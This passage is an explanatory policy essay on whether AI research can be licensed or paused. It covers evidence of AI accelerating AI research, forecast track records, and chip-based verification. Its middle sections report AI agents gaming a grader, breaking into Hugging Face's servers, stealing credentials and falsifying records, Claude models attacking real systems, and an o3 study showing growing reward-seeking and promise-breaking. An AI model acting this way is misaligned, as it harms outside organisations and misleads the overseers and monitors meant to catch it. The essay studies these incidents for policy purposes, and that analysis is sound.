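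METR's main evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

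Outsiders, including the legislators who have to decide whether to cap AI research, can't check most of this. Anthropic, the company best placed to measure the feedback loop, let one outside group, METR, look at the data. But it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be. Models improve through both more training compute and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast. She uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, speed grows with the square root of labor, so researchers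 would have to get four to nine times as much done. The formula Tadepalli used, which gives labor slightly more weight, implies about 3.5 to 7.4 times.

Cotra raises her figure to about ten because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's employees informally report a factor of about twelve, though people can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra writes that if the acceleration kept compounding, a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

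Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute for experiments. This is evidence against a compute shortage stopping the acceleration early, though one could still stop it later.

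### From capability to catastrophe

Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would address only part of the argument for a pause. Trend lines mainly support Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build powerful AI agents. If this were certain, his original estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. If it were also certain that people would have strong reasons to build them, the estimate would reach 9.9%. The rest of the argument depends on what the agents would try to do and whether anyone could stop them, which time horizons don't measure.

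The premises affect one another. Faster AI progress gives researchers less time to find faults and governments less time to prepare, so someone who expects it might also assign higher probabilities to the later premises. How much higher is a matter of judgment. A person can accept every METR chart and still oppose a pause because they think alignment is easy, while someone who thinks it is nearly impossible could want a pause even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled only every five years.

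### How past forecasts turned out

Several forecasts of AI's abilities can now be compared with events.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: specialists gave 25%, and superforecasters 7%, to the score AI later reached on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | It happened by mid-2025 |
| 2023 survey: AI would be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 27 years, or around 2050 | In December 2026 djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results |
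| Greenblatt: a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 was a serious possibility | GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Cotra, January 2026: a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year | A model reached about 12 hours within weeks |
| Expert panel, spring 2026: an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year | A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

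The tournament's specialists and superforecasters also underestimated AI on tests of mathematics and reading, and the superforecasters were further off each time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Cotra, a specialist, had tried to allow for faster progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that by March she already considered her January forecast much too conservative, although the 12-hour estimate could have been anywhere from about 5 to 66 hours.

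Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year but found that it had been only somewhat faster than before. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, looks too slow or too fast depending on the measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts METR's finding about Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. But according to Naam's comparison, the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's own work.

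Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how quickly AI would improve on well-defined problems. Legislators should therefore give at least somewhat less weight to a panel's median date for AGI when that date is late. But nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and forecasters who underestimate a model's math score have not necessarily underestimated the danger it poses.

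### What three researchers now think

Some researchers with long experience in the field have given much higher or more urgent estimates than the panels. In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. His reason was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He didn't say what probability he meant by "high".

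Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. According to a September 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, he personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk. His estimate therefore depends on what later models will be like, which he can't test yet.

In late November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. He defines this as an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. He has expected human-level AI in the late 2020s for well over a decade, originally because he thought computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. That prediction has held up better than most, but neither forecast covers whether such a system would be dangerous.

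All three know the technology well, and two of them have worked for years on making it safe. They also belong to the group whose estimates Narayanan and Kapoor suspect are too high. Christiano's reason is the easiest to check, because researchers can study whether today's models game their grading and what else they do when detection seems unlikely.

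## What AI systems have been observed to do

Christiano worried that models are learning to game their grading, and there was already a large real-world example. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, mainly to find out how an automatic grader would score their work.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved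 in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. On July 8 an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a storage system that all the agents could reach, and others replied. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the unsolved 198.

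Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without hacking their targets, and they could have passed by submitting those flags. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. The agents spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

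METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It took the reasons from their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Ninety-seven mentioned learning about the grader or gaining access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 mentioned obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Twenty-one mentioned helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

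OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 agent actions and found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it had shipped. After it shut the agents out on July 13, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

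OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided the test could continue. OpenAI rebuilt the storage system after an outage in early July, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests on July 7. It did not link its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

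Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent had apparently found the leaked credentials that others used in the attack, but it vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

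At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7% faked the result of a command. These were small tests, and their stated purpose was to fool the automatic grader. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One exception was an agent that sent Hugging Face malicious code with a harmless-sounding description.

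### What outsiders still can't check

OpenAI has called the incident both a "warning shot" and an "outlier scenario". It considers the incident an outlier because of the unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. But The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents violating their developers' or users' intentions, across all major AI companies.

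OpenAI's explanation is that training had rewarded some of this behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program. It exploited a flaw to copy the original and received a high score, which made similar cheating more likely later. OpenAI found that such probing of off-limits systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

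METR couldn't confirm this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training. The agreement also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI removed some information about the model's training from METR's report, and Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

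The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and although they didn't catch it lying, they couldn't rule that out. They also don't know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and the attack might have gone further if those agents had continued.

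### Anthropic's models in real systems

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during hacking tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. In all four, Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test setup had left the connection open.

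In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

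Anthropic first said that the models appeared to have mistaken the internet for a simulation, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was one. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the transcript with stronger clues that the systems it was attacking were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier transcript were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased in a way that let it continue.

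Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercises. Two other findings make this less reassuring. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm after Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer. One of Anthropic's monitors, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the attack was simulated.

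Anthropic found only these four incidents in a scan of about 481 million transcripts. That suggests such behavior is very rare, but few of those transcripts would have offered a model the same opportunity. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In every case the newer models first wrote, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may be a poor guide to what they would do in reality.

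Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently.

### An experiment on pleasing the grader

These incidents can't show what the models had learned to aim for. A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to earn a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

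They changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured whether its behavior followed. One copy of the model trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides, according to which the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. For two coding styles, A and B, the measure was

(share of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (share of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

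A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference. The two preferences must conflict because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

The team first tested the method on models it had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, though it did worse with a model trained to please users. The team then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed much less over the run when the documents put two of those other parties in conflict, so later versions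 had become more responsive to graders in particular.

Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
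|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were nearly 70 times as high in the first case as in the second for the late version, and about twice as high for the early version. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents, so they hadn't taught it to lie. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases, the late version mostly did the opposite of what the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted.

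Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test that tempted models to falsify reports. They also examined two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests through another group's training. One shifted 86 percentage points toward the grader's preferred style, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted 15 points, compared with 2.

The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, and the versions tested, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released, had received no safety training. Most of the tasks were short, and on two of the four main sets of coding tasks the increase was smaller and less certain. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. Above all, the experiment can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The second kind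 would be much more dangerous, because it would have no reason to behave well once graders could no longer affect it.

### Lessons from talking apes

Researchers have misread clever behavior before. In the 1970s several teams tried to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird", which some people took for a new word. She may have been naming the water and the bird separately.

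*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that researchers who tested whether apes could learn language in the 1970s attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. It warns of the same mistakes in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals.

Some of the 2026 evidence is easy to misread in these ways. Agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote about altruism and sacrifice, but a model trained on human writing can produce such words whatever causes its behavior. Anthropic now admits that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude wrote.

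A model may also recognize a designed test and adjust its behavior. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference openly in the instructions, some models identified it as a trap. Many scenarios are contrived so that dishonesty is the only way to finish the task, so they can't show how often a model would lie in ordinary work. Even a high rate of lying means little without a comparison. Højmark and colleagues included several comparisons, which makes their study much harder to dismiss than a collection of alarming transcripts.

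A skeptic can also explain both companies' incidents as ordinary engineering failures. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, let them all reach the same storage system, didn't run its monitors on these tests and let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI later found that its normal instructions and software for customers could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in this kind of test. It also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic thinks its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

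Nobody designed these situations to see whether a model would attack an outside company. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, whether or not words like "belief" and "sacrifice" apply to them. Poor isolation explains how they got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked a company that had nothing to do with their instructions. Still, this was far from ordinary use, since both companies had asked their models to hack something and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have.

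### How far the evidence supports the older arguments

The incidents are good evidence that training can produce aims nobody intended. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but its agents worked for a passing grade. They persisted because of a false belief about the grader, similar to those Højmark and colleagues had planted deliberately. Still, the aim of passing was close to the assigned task and far from a lasting desire to fill the world with paperclips. The clearest departure from assigned work came when some agents, by OpenAI's account, stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group.

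The evidence is also strong that models will use harmful means. The agents took access and credentials from outsiders, often while recognizing that this was outside their task. The idea of instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, because access and credentials are useful for many purposes. Some agents showed restraint. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. This suggests that scruples can affect a model's behavior, but not reliably.

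There is much weaker evidence that AI systems resist correction. Falsified records could make faults harder to find, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that a model focused on its grader would learn from safety training only what the grader checks. But METR found little reasoning about evading humans. Some agents that lost their access waited or told the others. Several deliberately risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the group, although Omohundro predicted that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off. The comparison is imperfect because ending one run doesn't delete the model.

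The evidence is weakest on whether AI systems are able to cause a catastrophe. The agents found previously unknown flaws and moved quickly through a real company's network, but they also overwrote one another's work, and METR found no sign that by July 13 they had discovered a general way to fool the grader. Hugging Face shut them out within days, and OpenAI later locked away the main model. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, knows the transcripts well and considered the incident more than halfway to a full takeover, but the remaining distance is a matter of judgment.

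Suppose the incidents persuaded someone to raise two of Carlsmith's estimates: the chance that alignment is hard, from 40% to 60%, and the chance that some misaligned agents seek power, from 65% to 80%. With his other figures unchanged, the risk would rise from about 5% to 9.5%. Those figures include a 40% chance that such agents succeed completely, and the events of 2026 provide little evidence about that.

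### What each side makes of the incident

Supporters of licensing can cite the incident as evidence that a leading company couldn't contain its own models. But a release license like the one in the MONITOR Act wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model. A rule requiring tests before internal use might not have helped either, since the attack happened during a test. A license would have had to cover training and the security of the test environment.

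People who want to slow AI development, such as Amodei, see the incident as evidence that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards. OpenAI itself now accepts "pacing capabilities when needed". It temporarily paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. However, some of the missing safeguards already existed, and OpenAI had just not used them in these tests. Extending them would justify a delay of months more easily than one of years.

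People who want a pause or a ban, such as Sanders, can point out that these agents were far from superintelligent, and argue that a company that can't contain them shouldn't build something stronger. A halt now would not remove the hacking ability that models already have. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach a comparable level soon.

Those who favor adaptation can instead conclude that better isolation, narrower permissions and working monitors would have prevented the damage. Dubach stresses that the incident involved a whole system of tools, permissions and monitoring, not only a model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*) and called for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’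 in wake of OpenAI attack*). His call for transparency fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for incident reporting. The incident fits less well with their expectation that organizations will withhold power from unreliable AI, since the staff who investigated the June alert let the test continue.

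## Whether a license requirement or a pause could be enforced

OpenAI's staff had an early warning in June 2026 and let the test continue. A license or a pause would give such decisions to someone outside the company, who would first have to find out what the company was doing. The hardware is the easiest thing for an outsider to check.

### Why enforcement starts with chips

Anyone can copy a training method or a model's weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, so they would fit on a portable drive.

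Chips are much easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. The largest known AI data center, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Even 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously and need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images.

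Control is most practical before a dangerous model exists. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't reassure a rival government, because training leaves copies on many machines and nobody knows how to prove that all are gone.

### What an inspector could find

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already prevent violations at known sites, if necessary by cutting the power, and could track new chips from the factory. Finding chips that are already hidden is much harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but it matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still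 leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If 1% of these were H100s in one cluster, they could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about four weeks.

The smaller a data center is, the harder it is to tell from an ordinary building. One program for analyzing satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. At 40% of peak speed, those 100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training, in about nine and a half months. If the owner actively hid the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

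A domestic licensing agency would have an easier job, because the leading companies own or rent their chips openly. It could compare a company's reports with its electricity use and its cloud providers' billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data centers whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Agencies also have little practice at checking companies' reports. Ansari found that the compute rules of the European Union and the United States had relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

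### How a fixed threshold weakens

Better training methods steadily weaken a fixed compute threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, as in the estimate MIRI's researchers cited, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 4 × 10²⁴, in three years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from early 2026, gives a newer estimate of about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

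The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The last column gives the training time on 16 H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside a monitored site.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 62 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 18 years |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 6 months |
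| 50 times | 8 × 10²⁰ | 35 hours |

At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore match one of today's largest models in three and a half years. The guess is shaky because published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the compute needed to match a capability someone else had already reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, and this is the rate that matters for a threshold. By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest gains appear only in large training runs. According to Epoch AI, that paper's results imply gains of about 2.2 times a year for runs of 10²³ operations, but they leave out improvements in training data.

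Those improvements may account for most of the recent gains, partly because developers now train small models on the output of larger ones. If so, a halt to larger models would slow how quickly the threshold becomes outdated, because developers could not build better large models to train the small ones on.

The falling price of using AI is a poor guide to how quickly training is becoming more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. A regulator who mistook the 900-fold figure for the gain in training efficiency would conclude that three years from now, one H100 could train today's largest models in under six minutes. These price declines also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and spending more on training to make a model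 cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but attributed only about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms.

The compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years, so the leading companies will stay above a fixed compute threshold for now. The threshold would miss developers who match today's frontier a few years later with less compute. This gap is acceptable for a license meant to get each new frontier model examined, but not for a pause, because someone could eventually go beyond today's frontier while staying under the threshold.

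A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Proposed limits have sometimes risen instead. In 2023 *Taking Control* suggested a cap of 10²⁴ operations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 2025 proposal by Miotti and others would prohibit only runs above 10²⁷.

### Smuggled chips, open weights and cheap upgrades

American export controls are the closest existing test of whether restrictions on AI chips can be enforced, and some chips get past them. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because the scale of the smuggling is poorly known.

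*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the case of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom US prosecutors charged in 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme replaced machines that had already left with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers. An inspector could not have detected the swap from the labels alone, but would have detected it by making each server run a calculation.

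Foreign open-weight models are another way around a license requirement. If an American regulator refused to license a model, criminals might only have to wait for a foreign open-weight model to match it, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect would take a few months. A government could forbid its companies to use the foreign model, but criminals would ignore the rule.

Foreign developers could take longer to catch up if they depend on American progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modeled a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up because it would have less and less to copy. Gan borrowed the twelve-month assumption from the AI Futures Project. In Gan's model, it requires the follower to get 81% of its progress from the leader at first.

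Companies can also make a model more capable without another large training run. Ansari lists several ways around a threshold, including further training of an existing model, using a large model to teach a small one, and giving a finished model more computing time for each problem. MIRI's draft treaty includes a separate cap of 10²³ operations on training after the main run, intended to limit some of these methods.

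Training thresholds don't count the compute a company spends running agents. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that used the message board shared discoveries and stolen access without any further training. SB 27's cap on research compute would close part of this gap, but inspectors would have to distinguish agents doing AI research from those serving customers, preferably without reading trade secrets or private conversations.

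### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

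At a November meeting in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

None of these announcements limits training or provides for inspections. But if AI agents in one country accidentally attacked computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick explanation through the incident channel might keep the victim from treating the attack as an act of war.

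### What the two countries could verify

The table combines assessments of how two rivals could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. The assessments come from Ansari, from Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Method | What it could reveal | When it could work |
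|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Whether chips have left | Now, if governments allow access |
| Power readings | Roughly how much computing a site does | Now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Now, with uncertain results |
| Timed signals to each chip | Roughly where the chip is | Soon |
| Devices that monitor data passing between chips | Whether chips do what their owner says | Perhaps two years to design and test one version |
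| Repeating parts of a training run on computers both sides trust | Whether the owner's records are true | After more research |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |

The timed signals work because no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip responds to a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then respond in its place.

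Built-in meters would be the most precise tool, but even if work began now, they wouldn't be widespread until between 2032 and 2034. Until then, the two countries would have to rely on physical access instead. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could work this way, given enough political will. If inspectors still had doubts about a site, its owner could switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they were off, but this would stop any useful work the chips were doing.

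Baker and colleagues recommend combining several independent methods of detecting secret projects. If three methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a project, it would escape all three only one time in eight. This holds only if the methods fail independently, and a small, loyal team at a military base might evade whistleblowers, interviewers and inspectors at once.

Detection also has to come early enough for the other country to respond. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier. The weaker country would need twelve months at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Monitoring has to become stricter to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring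 extends this to about 32 months, far short of the five-year pause in *AI 2040*. Gan's figures are illustrative and depend on assumed national interests, but this is a real weakness in any pause that lets chip production continue. Capping production would make the catch-up time shrink more slowly, but would be expensive for the chip industry.

### Earlier attempts at restraint

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The pause was short, and few laboratories could do the experiments. Most of those laboratories depended on public grants, and none had a product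 to sell. The scientists also knew how to make the work safer, by using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria. AI also has few frontier developers, but they have billions of dollars at stake and no agreed method of containing the risks as sealed laboratories did.

In October 2014, the US government paused gain-of-function research by stopping new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It could enforce the pause simply by withholding money, but the pause didn't bind private or foreign laboratories. Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. They exempted several, and in 2016 the National Institutes of Health decided that bat coronavirus research it was funding in Wuhan fell outside the pause, which critics still dispute. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such projects case by case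 before funding them. An AI regulator would face similar disputes over which research makes models more capable, and it couldn't stop the work by cutting off grants.

Nuclear arms control is the best evidence that rivals can accept intrusive checks. The first US–Soviet limits, in 1972, relied on satellites that could count missile silos. The START treaty of 1991 added on-site inspections, and Barnett cites it as a precedent for AI. Its successor, New START, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. They stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The inspections worked while both governments wanted the limits, but they couldn't preserve the treaty after relations collapsed.

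These treaties could also survive some cheating. Each side kept more than a thousand warheads, so hiding ten more would hardly have changed the balance. But if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, a single hidden project could matter far more. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a country can hide a large program when a treaty has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it while secretly running the largest biological weapons program in history.

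### Surveillance and force

Enforcing a domestic license would require powers that governments already use to regulate banks and drug companies. The agency would need access to the records and data centers of a few developers, protection for whistleblowers, and the authority to impose fines or stop a training run. The developers are easy to find and have a lot to lose. Cloud providers would also have to identify their largest customers and share information about them, because a developer could split a training run among several providers. Most people and businesses would never deal with the agency.

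A pause in one country could rely on the same powers, but a worldwide pause would require much broader enforcement. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would apply to sites with as few as 17 H100s. Inspectors would have to enter military facilities, or countries would suspect each other of keeping unaccounted-for chips there. Governments would also have to enforce the limits on research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that forbidden improvements to training data could be hard to detect.

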